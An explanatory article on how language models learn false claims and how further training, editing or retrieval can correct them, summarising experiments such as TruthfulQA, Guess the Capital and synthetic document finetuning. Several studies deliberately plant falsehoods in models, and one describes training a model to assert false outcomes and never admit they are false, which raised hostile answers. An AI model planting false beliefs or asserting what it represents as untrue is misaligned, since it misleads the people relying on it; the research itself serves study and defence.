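# Correcting learned errors in trained language models through further data

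## What a learned error is and how to tell that it has been corrected

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Nearly everything it can state about the world comes from the text its developers trained it on, and some of that text is wrong. A learned error is a false claim or faulty procedure that a model reproduces because its training made it likely. Developers can try to remove the error by training the model further on corrective data, meaning text or examples chosen to replace the error with the truth. They can also edit the model's internal numbers directly, train the model to behave as if it had never seen the bad material (unlearning), or change how much each training example counts. It is hard to tell whether any of these methods worked, because a model can answer one question correctly and repeat the error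 in the next.

### How a false sentence becomes the likely one

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The string DEEPSEEK may become the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a sequence of tokens into a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text.

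The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from the training data, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. For a single token, the loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that token 0.01. Each training step shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

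That formula does not refer to truth. Suppose a body of text contains a hundred sentences that begin "If you smash a mirror, you will", of which eighty end with having seven years of bad luck and twenty with sweeping up glass. The loss is lowest for a model that gives the superstition a probability of 0.8. Something like this seems to have happened in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked four sizes of GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest, with 350 million weights, answered only "You smash a mirror." The largest, with 175 billion, answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

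Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers can later continue pretraining on new documents. Fine-tuning covers any later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Some fine-tuning uses rewards instead of imitation, which lets a developer penalise a falsehood to which the model assigns a high probability. Zhicheng Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning rewrites the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though people often picture it as a removable filter over an untouched core. Because these weights change, further training can correct a learned error, but it can also damage the model's knowledge of related facts. A correction that a user types into the prompt changes no weights,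 and its effect ends when the text is no longer in the model's input.

### Kinds of wrong answer

Wrong answers have different origins, and the origin decides what sort of repair makes sense.

The mirror superstition is a common human falsehood. Lin and colleagues coined the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer with high likelihood on the model's training distribution. Their examples from GPT-3 include the claims that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles may lead to arthritis. Many people have written such claims, so they appear in many of the training texts.

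Other false claims come from a handful of bad sources. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" does not refer to a real technique. According to Gizmodo, it probably originated when software read straight across the parallel columns of a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. The phrase has since appeared in scientific papers and, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, in outputs of Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology call such errors digital fossils.

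A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false claim it has just retrieved, in which case its weights contain no error to correct. This may have happened with bixonimania, a skin disease that a researcher invented to test chatbots. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", as Smithsonian magazine reported. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT also treated it as real.

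An outdated fact was true when the model's developers collected the training text. The weights stay fixed after training, so they don't reflect later changes. Many products handle this by retrieving current documents and placing them in the prompt. On FreshQA, a question set built around changing facts, retrieval raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 33 to 49 percent. The old fact is still in the weights, so the model may still repeat it when retrieval fails.

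A learned error can also be a faulty procedure. Students who solve ax = b(cx + d) often multiply only the first term in the bracket and write ax = bcx + d, when the right side should be bcx + bd. In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on mistakes of this kind to simulate students. The models learned a mistake only when the training examples showed the intermediate steps, no matter how many examples with just the wrong final answer the researchers supplied. So a faulty procedure is more general than a list of wrong results, and a repair has to correct the step where the error occurs.

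Finally, a model may guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. They show that such guesses arise even when the training data has no errors. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20 percent of them wrong. Models often keep guessing after later training, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

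A guess that a model makes because it lacks a fact is not a learned error. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, because a learned error tends to produce the same false answer each time, while guesses vary. The remedy for a gap in knowledge is to supply the missing fact or train the model to abstain, whereas correcting a learned error means replacing a wrong answer that the model already favours with the true one.

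Many experiments on correction plant a falsehood in a model and then try to remove it, so that the researchers know exactly what was added. An error that a model absorbed from thousands of documents during pretraining may be harder to remove than a recently planted one, so these experiments may understate the difficulty of correcting it.

### TruthfulQA and its troubles

TruthfulQA was the first widely used test for imitative falsehoods. Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested their early questions on the largest GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they wrote another 380 without that filter. The best model they tested answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human participant with internet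 access. This scoring was lenient because it counted "No comment" as truthful. Only 21 percent of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of the human's.

Larger models did worse, which was the result that drew most attention. In one family, the largest model was 17 percent less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. If models learn false answers by imitating their training text, larger models should give more of them, because they fit that text more closely. But the questions were chosen partly to trip up a large model, so the larger models might have failed for some other reason, such as odd phrasing. To check this, the researchers asked ordinary trivia questions with the same syntax. The larger models did better on these, which supports the imitation explanation.

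The trend did not last. By early 2025, most of the highest scores came from the most capable models, and even models without fine-tuning improved with size. Fine-tuning contributed to the improvement, since Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Many of the true answers in TruthfulQA can be identified without reading the question, so a high score is weaker evidence of truthfulness than it seemed. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. The benchmark's makers replaced that version with pairs of one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the new answers, such as their length, hedging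 and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked out the true answers with 68.9 percent accuracy, where chance is 50 percent. Accuracy fell to 62.5 percent without the negation count, which would be expected to help because "no" is often the right reply to a question about a myth. The researchers have released a cleaned set of 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the same classifier does barely better than chance.

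Training meant to correct errors could raise a model's score on the uncleaned pairs just by making it more likely to begin its answers with "No", without teaching it any facts.

### Not knowing and not saying

A model may answer a question wrongly even when its weights encode the correct answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured storage and recall separately. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the text that preceded it in the source. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it correctly: two phrasings in the direction of the source text and two with subject and object swapped.

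The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Yet they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first, and 11 to 12 percent even with reasoning. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most popular. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63 percent of the obscure ones and 85 percent of the popular ones. The models also had more trouble with reversed questions, but not when they could pick the answer from a list. Rephrasing a question without reversing it made no significant difference.

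The figures would probably be lower for facts that appear in fewer places than those in Wikipedia. Still, given these figures, corrective data may sometimes have to train a model to produce facts it already stores, reliably and in more settings than the one where it first learned them, rather than teach it new facts.

A model that reliably states a fact when asked for it may still fail to use that fact while doing another task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 requests that each contained a false premise. One request was to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it first launched in 2008. When asked plainly, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that the car reached customers in 2012. The researchers then made the same request as part of a routine task, a literature review in formal academic prose and LaTeX format, limited to exactly what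 the user had outlined. This time the model wrote about the 2008 launch without correcting the date.

Each of the eight models corrected 80 to 99 percent of the false premises when they were presented alone. When the premises a model had corrected were placed inside a task, it failed to correct between 19 percent (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 90 percent (GPT-5.1) of them. The test design raises these failure rates, because the researchers tried up to ten framings per premise and counted the premise as a failure if the model missed it in any one of them. With a single combined framing, six of the models accepted the false premise outright in 4 to 60 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 percent for the bare request.

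The effect of the framing depends heavily on its wording. Some versions included phrases such as "no disclaimers needed", which come close to asking the model not to object. Adding only a background story, such as a thesis to write, raised outright acceptance by an average of 0.4 percentage points. A mild instruction to add nothing extra raised it by about 10 points, and a length limit by about 9. The harm therefore comes mostly from requests that leave no room for an objection, rather than from the task setting itself.

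Chen and colleagues also examined one open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and found that its internal representation of the false claim was almost identical with and without the task. The claim's surprisal, a measure of how improbable the model rated its words, was closely correlated across the two conditions (r = 0.96). They conclude that the model registers the error and fails to act on it. The correlation is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, since the same words would probably get similar probabilities in both prompts whether they were true or false. The model's rejection of the same claim when it stood alone is stronger evidence.

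These premises came from users and were not learned errors, but the lesson applies to learned errors too, because a model that passes a quiz on a corrected fact may still repeat the old falsehood when it drafts a report.

### Tests of a successful correction

It takes more than one question to tell whether an error has been corrected. The table lists seven tests, using the false belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis as an example.

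| Test | What counts as passing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model gives the truth when asked outright | "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?" |
| Rewordings | The answer holds across phrasings, languages and reversed questions | "Name some habits that cause arthritis." |
| Consequences | Conclusions that depend on the fact change with it | "Would a ban on knuckle cracking cut arthritis rates?" |
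| Use in a task | The truth governs work in which nobody asks about it | A leaflet on preventing arthritis |
| Resistance to challenge | The answer survives pushback without new evidence | "My doctor told me the opposite." |
| Locality | Unrelated knowledge and abilities stay as they were | Joint injuries still count as a risk for arthritis |
| Survival through later training | The correction outlasts further training on other material | All of the above, after fine-tuning on customer service chats |

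Researchers use "generality" to cover rewordings, consequences and task use. Measurements of "belief depth" combine several of these tests. A correction can pass the test in the first row and fail the rest when the model has learned little more than a reply to one question.

Locality needs its own test because training on some problems can change how a model answers others. When Liu and colleagues trained models to make a single algebra mistake, the models also began to make it on problems where it didn't apply, and they solved fewer of those problems correctly. Mixing in correct examples, as little as a quarter of the training set, was enough to keep the mistake from spreading. Corrections could spread in the same way, so a model trained only on debunkings of health myths may start to reject sound advice.

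The last row matters because developers usually keep training a model for other purposes after correcting it. Later training can erase earlier knowledge, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting.

### The margin

Pass or fail is a coarse measure, and it hides how close a model came. A finer one compares the probabilities that the model gives to the true and the false answer after the same question:

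m = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

A positive margin m means the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false one, and a negative margin means the reverse. The loss on an answer is its negative log probability, so m is also the loss on the false answer minus the loss on the true one.

If a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.02 and the false answer 0.30 before any correction, the margin is m = ln(0.02/0.30), or about −2.7. If training on the true statement then raises the true answer's probability tenfold, to 0.20, and leaves the false answer at 0.30, the margin rises to about −0.4, but the model still gives the false answer a higher probability. The margin becomes positive only when the true answer is more probable than the false one. With probabilities of 0.40 for the true answer and 0.10 for the false one, for example, it is about 1.4.

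The original multiple-choice score in TruthfulQA was similar. It divided the total probability of the true answers by the total probability of all the listed answers. With one true and one false answer, the score is 1/(1 + e^−m), or 6, 40 and 80 percent in the three cases above.

The margin has its own weaknesses. Every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so a long true answer can score lower than a short false one just because it is longer. Comparing answers of similar length, or averaging over several wordings, reduces this problem. The margin also depends on the prompt. It may be well above zero, say 1.4, when the model answers a direct question, but fall below zero when the model is partway through a literature review.

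## Training on the true statement: what it repairs and what it leaves

The simplest way to correct a learned error is to train the model further on sentences that state the truth. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a developer can collect sentences that identify Canberra as the capital and run ordinary next-token training on them. In most experiments this fixes the answer to the direct question. Performance on tasks that depend on the answer recovers less reliably, and in one experiment the correction made it much worse.

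### One training step

A model computes a score z_i for each token i in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

Suppose that the true answer t and the false answer f are each a single token. The loss on the true answer is −log p_t. Its slope with respect to a token's score, as *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) sets out, is that token's probability, minus one if the token is the true answer. Training moves every score against its slope, so a step of size η does two things to the answers:

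- the true answer's score rises by η(1 − p_t)
- the false answer's score falls by ηp_f

Every probability has the same sum in its denominator, so that sum cancels out of the margin m = log p_t − log p_f, which leaves m = z_t − z_f. One step therefore raises the margin by

Δm = η(1 − p_t + p_f)

| Stage | p_t | p_f | Margin m | Gain from one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0.05 | 0.90 | −2.9 | 1.85η |
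| Just after the answer flips | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.95η |
| Near the end of training | 0.97 | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.05η |

The push is 37 times weaker near the end than at the start. Suppose, to simplify, that the two answers share all the probability and that η is 0.1. Raising the true answer from 5 to 50 percent then takes about 20 steps, reaching 95 percent takes roughly 105 more, and reaching 99 percent takes roughly another 400. If training stops soon after the true answer becomes the more likely one, its lead is small, and a different wording or some later training can reverse it.

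This derivation treats the scores as if training could adjust them one by one. In practice a step changes the weights, and the weights also determine the scores on every other prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) restates a formula by Ren and Sutherland for the effect on a prompt x′ of a small training step on the prompt x with answer y:

Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

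G is the slope derived above. A converts changes in scores into changes in log probability. K, the kernel, measures how much a weight change that moves the scores on one prompt also moves them on the other. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes this as the similarity of the two prompts in the model's gradient space. A correction should therefore carry over well to a close rewording, but it may carry over poorly to a prompt that uses the same fact in a very different way.

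Text on other subjects doesn't directly train the model to favour Canberra over Sydney. A cake recipe, for example, has no position where the next token is the capital of Australia. Training on it can still shift the margin between the two cities through shared weights, but the shift could go either way.

### How exposures add up and fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how each exposure to a fact affects what a model learns. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and inserted passages about invented things such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, at intervals of 100 training steps. Each exposure raised the log probability of the facts in the passage, which then fell until the next exposure.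 The gain was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for conclusions that combined several sentences.

The gain faded quickly at first and then more slowly. Between steps t₁ and t₂ after the peak, the fraction of the gain that remained fell by about a · log(t₂/t₁), so each doubling of the time reduced it by the same amount. For copied sentences, a was 0.25 when the ten exposures were identical and 0.21 when each one was a paraphrase. Identical exposures produced larger immediate gains, but those gains faded faster, so the two methods were at a similar level after 2,000 steps.

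Chang and colleagues concluded that a model never learns a fact that comes up too rarely, because each gain disappears before the next exposure. However, *LMEnt* (2025) found that frequency alone does not determine what a model learns and forgets. Chang and colleagues also found that gains faded faster when they cut the batch size, the number of text sequences per training step, from 2,048 to 128. Corrective training generally uses small batches, so a correction may need more repetition than the same fact would have needed in pretraining.

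When a model learns an invented fact, it has no old answer to displace. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied how two answers compete by training models on falsehoods that contradicted facts they had already learned. They paired each of 52 facts with a plausible wrong answer (Marseille as the capital of France, 78 as the atomic number of gold) and wrote statements of both in styles ranging from forum posts to academic prose. They then continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these statements alone and varied the share that was false.

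| False share of the training text | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

Answers that matched neither version mostly stayed between 25 and 35 percent of the total, so the models were switching from one answer to the other rather than becoming vaguer. The switches came in sudden jumps after long plateaus. The measure may explain part of this pattern, since the margin between the two answers can rise steadily for a thousand steps but change the preferred answer only when it crosses zero.

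When models were trained on equal shares of true and false text, fewer than a third of their answers were false, presumably because their earlier training still favoured the truth. When a developer corrects a learned error, the earlier training favours the falsehood. If earlier training has an equally strong effect in that case, which Churina and colleagues did not test, corrective data that is half true and half false would often leave the error in place.

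### Guess the Capital

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) give the most detailed comparison of repairs. They planted false claims about capitals in language models, then checked whether restoring the facts also restored decisions that depended on them.

The planted statements were sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For each model trained on them, the researchers trained a control on the same number of sentences, with the same templates, order and random seed, but with the true capitals. Extra training on hundreds of short sentences can harm a model even if every sentence is true, so the control showed how much of the damage came from the extra training itself. A second truthful model with a different seed showed how much two undamaged models disagree by chance.

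The decision task is a game called Guess the Capital. A board shows eight city cards, including the true capital of some country and the planted one. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" Each card has its own pattern of seven yeses and noes, and the program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so a single wrong answer cannot change the pick. The program's rule is fixed and the training text contains nothing about the game, so the pick can change only if the model's answers change.

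Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion weights, on 1,000 false statements per fact. When asked directly, the models then favoured the planted capital in 95.8 to 100 percent of comparisons. In the game they picked it on only 2.7 to 21.3 percent of boards, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the controls did. Game accuracy fell by more than that in most models. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, scored 61.7 percent, compared with 88.1 percent for its control. In many of the extra errors, the models chose a third card, because a mixture of answers, some fitting Paris and some fitting Berlin, can match the pattern for Madrid.

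A correct direct answer could also hide damage. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly, but its average margin in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token. These facts accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the model's choice had moved from the true card to the planted one.

### Two repairs compared

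The researchers tried two repairs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, using 2,048 training updates for each. In replay, they trained the model further on true statements about countries whose capitals they had not falsified. In truthful correction, they trained it on the true statements about the affected countries. They also gave both treatments to the controls.

Replay did not remove the falsehoods. The number of answers that began with the planted city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, with an increase in every run. Smaller trials with Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B gave similar results. After more background text, the models still completed 11 and 12 of 12 sentences with the planted capital. After truthful correction, both models completed all 12 correctly. Neither produced a planted capital on 48 further questions, even after another 512,000 tokens of text that did not mention the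 affected countries.

These falsehoods lasted far longer than one might expect from Chang and colleagues' findings. In the main experiment, the models were trained on each falsehood at least a thousand times, compared with at most ten times for the facts about Mars. A falsehood can also become less probable without the truth becoming more probable, and the model may then keep giving the false answer.

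After training on the true statements, the models favoured the correct facts but did not apply them in the game. In one version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones during the original training. After correction, these models favoured the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of direct comparisons, but their game accuracy was 10.8 percent, below the 12.5 percent expected from picking cards at random. Controls that received the same correction scored 88.4 percent in the game.

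Tian and Rizoiu describe this as a correction that restores the answer but not the decisions built on it. But they also report that the same models scored between 81.1 and 93.5 percent in the game before the correction, which suggests that most of their decisions had survived the false training and that the correction destroyed them.

The old falsehood did not cause the new errors either. The models chose the planted card on only 25 of 825 boards. They had recovered the fact but lost the ability to answer the game's questions about it. Their answers had become almost random, with "true" given to 50.1 percent of the questions where that was right and 49.0 percent of those where it was wrong. On questions that put the true and the planted capital in the same group of four, the right answer is the same whichever capital the model favours, yet the corrected models got only 39.1 percent of these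 right, compared with 86.1 percent for the corrected controls.

The controls received identical sentences and kept the ability, so the cause must involve the earlier false training. The one-step formula suggests a possible explanation. A control already gives the true capital a high probability, so each corrective sentence barely changes the model. In a model that has learned the false capital, the same sentence produces a large update, and many large updates from short, uniform sentences could damage neighbouring skills. The researchers did not test this explanation.

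Correction worked much better when the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them, with 1,000 false and 465 true statements per fact. Both groups then reached 98.8 percent on direct comparisons, and the models that had learned the falsehoods fell only from 88.8 to 82.7 percent in the game. These models still favored the truth less strongly, with median margins between 4.5 and 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 for corrected controls. When the researchers told the models to play as if the false capital were right, those previously trained on falsehoods did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the controls.

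Most natural errors probably resemble this milder case, since the web usually contains the truth as well as the myth. But the two versions also differed in numerical precision and in how the researchers assigned the false capitals, so the retained truths may not fully explain the better outcome.

The correction results come from one model and three runs, each with its own random seed and set of 11 capitals. The researchers tried nine combinations of a model and a type of fact, including atomic numbers and postal abbreviations. In six of them, even the truthfully trained models played too badly for the test to be meaningful. In two of the remaining three, some of the controls also fell below the required accuracy after correction. The share of false statements was also high, at about 35 percent of the training tokens in the game experiments on the smallest Qwen models. The collapse shows that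 a model can give the corrected answer and still make very bad decisions, but it gives little idea of how often this happens.

### When the number fades and the story stays

Real misinformation usually comes as a story, not a single word like the name of a capital. Tian and Rizoiu also studied Facebook posts from January 2020 claiming that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that summer's bushfires. According to the police, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action over fires, and 24 of them had been charged with deliberately lighting one. The posts had presented the larger figure as the number of arson arrests.

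The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The 100 passages made up less than 2 percent of the training tokens. They then asked the model for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

Models trained on the false posts generated claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number of arrests as 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

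A follow-up experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the phrase "arrests for arson" led to claims of arson arrests in 58.3 percent of answers, even when the number was correct (24). Passages that used the wrong number, 183, but described the people as charged over alleged deliberately lit fires never led to such claims. Corrective data for a claim like this has to replace the description of what happened, because correcting only the number leaves the false description in place.

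Models trained on the corrected posts usually described the charges properly but often wrongly gave the number charged as 14. They stated a wrong number in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as the models trained on the false posts. Because these models were never trained on the false posts, the experiment shows what a model learns from a correction but not whether the correction can undo an earlier error.

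### Reciting a fact without using or believing it

Repeating one true sentence mainly teaches a model to recite it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, most of which contradict ordinary knowledge, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled below −10 °C. They marked each answer twice. The strict mark required the right conclusion, for example that a vessel made of the metal would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen. The lenient mark accepted any answer that stated the relevant fact.

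When models were trained on the same sentence in two fixed formats, their lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than their strict ones. They could often state the fact but not answer the question that depended on it. Training longer on the same sentence did not consistently improve their answers to such questions, while training on varied restatements cut the gap between lenient and strict scores to 3 or 4 points.

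Repetition also led to worse recall of earlier facts when the researchers taught one fact after another. After twenty facts, models trained on repeated sentences answered 1 percent of the questions about the earlier ones correctly, compared with 46 percent for models trained on varied examples. The facts were still partly stored in the weights, however. When a model failed every question about a fact, its log probability for the plain statement typically kept 69 percent of the original gain. Calderon and colleagues' distinction between storing a fact and recalling it therefore applies to corrections too.

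A model can also give the old answer when the question is reworded. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) measured how often this happens after training with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. After a single update, a Qwen model still gave the outdated answer to 9.8 percent of reworded questions on CounterFact, a test built from deliberately false facts, and to 6.8 percent on another test. After a long series of updates, the old knowledge appeared in 11.5 percent of cases in one model and 17.1 percent in another.

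More worryingly, a model may state a new fact while its internal activity still favours the old one. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to assert false outcomes for 12 recent events. They then tested it with a truth probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model represents a statement as true. They also asked the trained model unrelated questions designed to bring out harmful or hostile attitudes.

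All the trained models asserted the false outcome, but those that still represented the true one more strongly gave more misaligned answers to the unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Misalignment also depended on how the researchers introduced the falsehood. In one version, they generated the training answers by telling a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In another, they described a coherent world in which that outcome had happened. The coherent version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

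Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update that contradicts a model's earlier training is indistinguishable to the model from a falsehood. A shallow correction could therefore have the same side effect, although they tested only planted falsehoods, not true updates. They recommend checking both whether a model can state a new fact and whether it represents that fact as true.

### Outdated facts and official mistakes

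In most of the experiments above, researchers planted the errors. The largest experiments on errors that models picked up by themselves concern outdated facts.

In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions, from February to July 2024, of Wikidata, the database of facts linked to Wikipedia. They turned the changes into 506,035 questions with answers. Before any update, five open models with about seven or eight billion weights failed to answer 82 percent of the questions correctly. Many of these failures were gaps in knowledge rather than learned errors, because the changes include newly added facts and obscure ones, such as the name of Omar Khayyám's doctoral advisor.

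The researchers trained the models on the new answers in eight batches. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning worked well for roughly the first 100,000 updates. After that, accuracy fell to its starting level or below. It fell most on questions about related facts that should not have changed and on questions that required combining two facts.

A small change to the method prevented most of the decline. After each batch, the researchers blended the newly trained matrices with the earlier ones instead of continuing from the new ones alone. The blended models learned more slowly at first, but they overtook ordinary fine-tuning after about 100,000 updates. They also forgot little, and training on new batches sometimes improved their answers on old ones.

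Retrieving the stored answers without changing the weights worked better still. It gave nearly perfect accuracy on the original questions and 78.6 percent on reworded ones, at up to twice the running time. It barely helped with questions that combined two facts, because the search found both only about 10 percent of the time. These results suggest that fine-tuning is practical for correcting a few thousand known errors, though retrieval or blending looks safer when facts change constantly.

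The number of updates does not measure how much training each one takes. *KARLA* (2026) replaced all the stored facts about each of its chosen entities with those of another entity of the same type. Models then needed hundreds of steps of LoRA training to learn the revised facts, though larger models adapted faster. These changes were artificial and more drastic than most real ones.

Developers can also keep training a whole model on recent web pages and rely on the new text to displace old facts. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, did this with 114 successive collections of web pages. By mixing in older text and adjusting the learning rate, they produced a model with about the same loss on unseen text as one retrained from scratch. That loss is an average over all kinds of text, so we cannot tell from it whether any particular outdated fact has changed.

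New text may not contain the correction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a public dataset of legal training text for mistakes in European Union laws that the EU had later corrected in its official journal. Of the 2,082 passages he could check, 95.5 percent still had the original mistake.

He then asked five models 59 questions about serious corrections. More than half of the answers gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. Of the rest, 45 percent gave the erroneous one, which is close to what guessing would produce, and a separate test found no sign that training on such legal text had made a model favour the mistakes. But on three questions all five models gave the erroneous version. In one case, they all described a safety test for plastics that touch food as optional, although the corrected law requires it.

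When Gracia showed the models both versions of a passage without labels, they picked the corrected one 53 percent of the time. When he added each version's date and labeled one of them "corrigendum", the four larger models picked the corrected one 99 to 100 percent of the time. Corrective data might work better if it names the mistake it replaces and gives the date of the change, but he tried the labels in prompts, not in training. One AI model, Claude, made nearly all the study's judgments, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool he used.

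## Teaching the correction through many varied documents

In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, models that trained on varied restatements of a fact could use it almost as often as they could state it. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses much more variety. A language model writes thousands of recipes, news reports, manuals and forum posts that all presuppose the same claim, and researchers then train the target model on them as if they were ordinary web pages. So far they have mostly used SDF to plant falsehoods, because some safety experiments need a model with a known false belief. The claim does not have to be false, so a developer could also use SDF to replace a learned error with the truth, but there is much less evidence for that use.

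### Why variety teaches more than repetition

Once a model can complete a corrected sentence, repeating that sentence changes the model little, while training on text from any setting where it still errs produces a large update. Suppose a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A developer trains it on the sentence "Bake the cake at 350°F" until, after "Bake the cake at", it gives 350 a probability of 0.97 and 450 a probability of 0.02. By the one-step formula, another copy of the sentence raises the margin by only 0.05η. But when the same model writes code for a smart oven, it may still give 350 a probability of 0.30 and 450 a probability of 0.60. A step on that text would raise the margin there by 1.3η, 26 times as much.

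Thousands of documents that share little wording make it harder for the model to learn the fact only as a specific string of words. The documents can also state the fact in both directions, which matters because a model trained only on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) write in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* that a model needs hundreds to thousands of diverse representations of a fact to learn it. The web supplies these for well-known subjects but not for obscure ones. The researchers tried to teach Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, the contents of 265 articles and short books totaling about 1.3 million tokens.

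In the EntiGraph algorithm, a language model first reads a source text and lists its important entities, such as people, places and concepts. Then, for each pair and triplet of entities, it rereads the source and writes an analysis of how they are related. A text with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so even a short article can yield thousands of different passages. Because the source is in the model's context each time, the model is less likely to make up facts.

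EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Yang and colleagues trained Llama on the result, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the sources without letting it consult them. Each doubling of the number of synthetic tokens raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. With all 455 million, the model made 80 percent of the improvement that access to the sources would have given it. Training on the original texts or on paraphrases of them worked much worse, and the benefit of further paraphrases soon shrank. Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but rarely draws out new connections between its parts.

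EntiGraph filled gaps in a model's knowledge, because Yang and colleagues looked for sources that pretraining data covers poorly. Correcting an error also requires replacing an existing answer, so it may take more text per fact.

### From one description to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe a pipeline for claims that contradict what a model has learned. They used it to plant bad baking advice, including the 450°F oven and frozen butter. Run in the other direction, to restore the correct advice, it would go like this:

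1. The developer writes a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim holds. For a correction this is the real world. Bakers preheat the oven to 350°F and use butter at room temperature, and the description explains why a much hotter oven burns the outside before the middle is done.
2. A language model condenses the description into key facts, such as the oven temperature and the state of the butter.
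3. For each key fact, the model lists types of document that might mention it, such as recipes, oven manuals, cookery-school handouts and forum threads.
4. It turns each type into specific ideas. One might be a thread started by someone whose sponge keeps coming out black at the edges and raw in the centre.
5. It drafts several documents for each idea.
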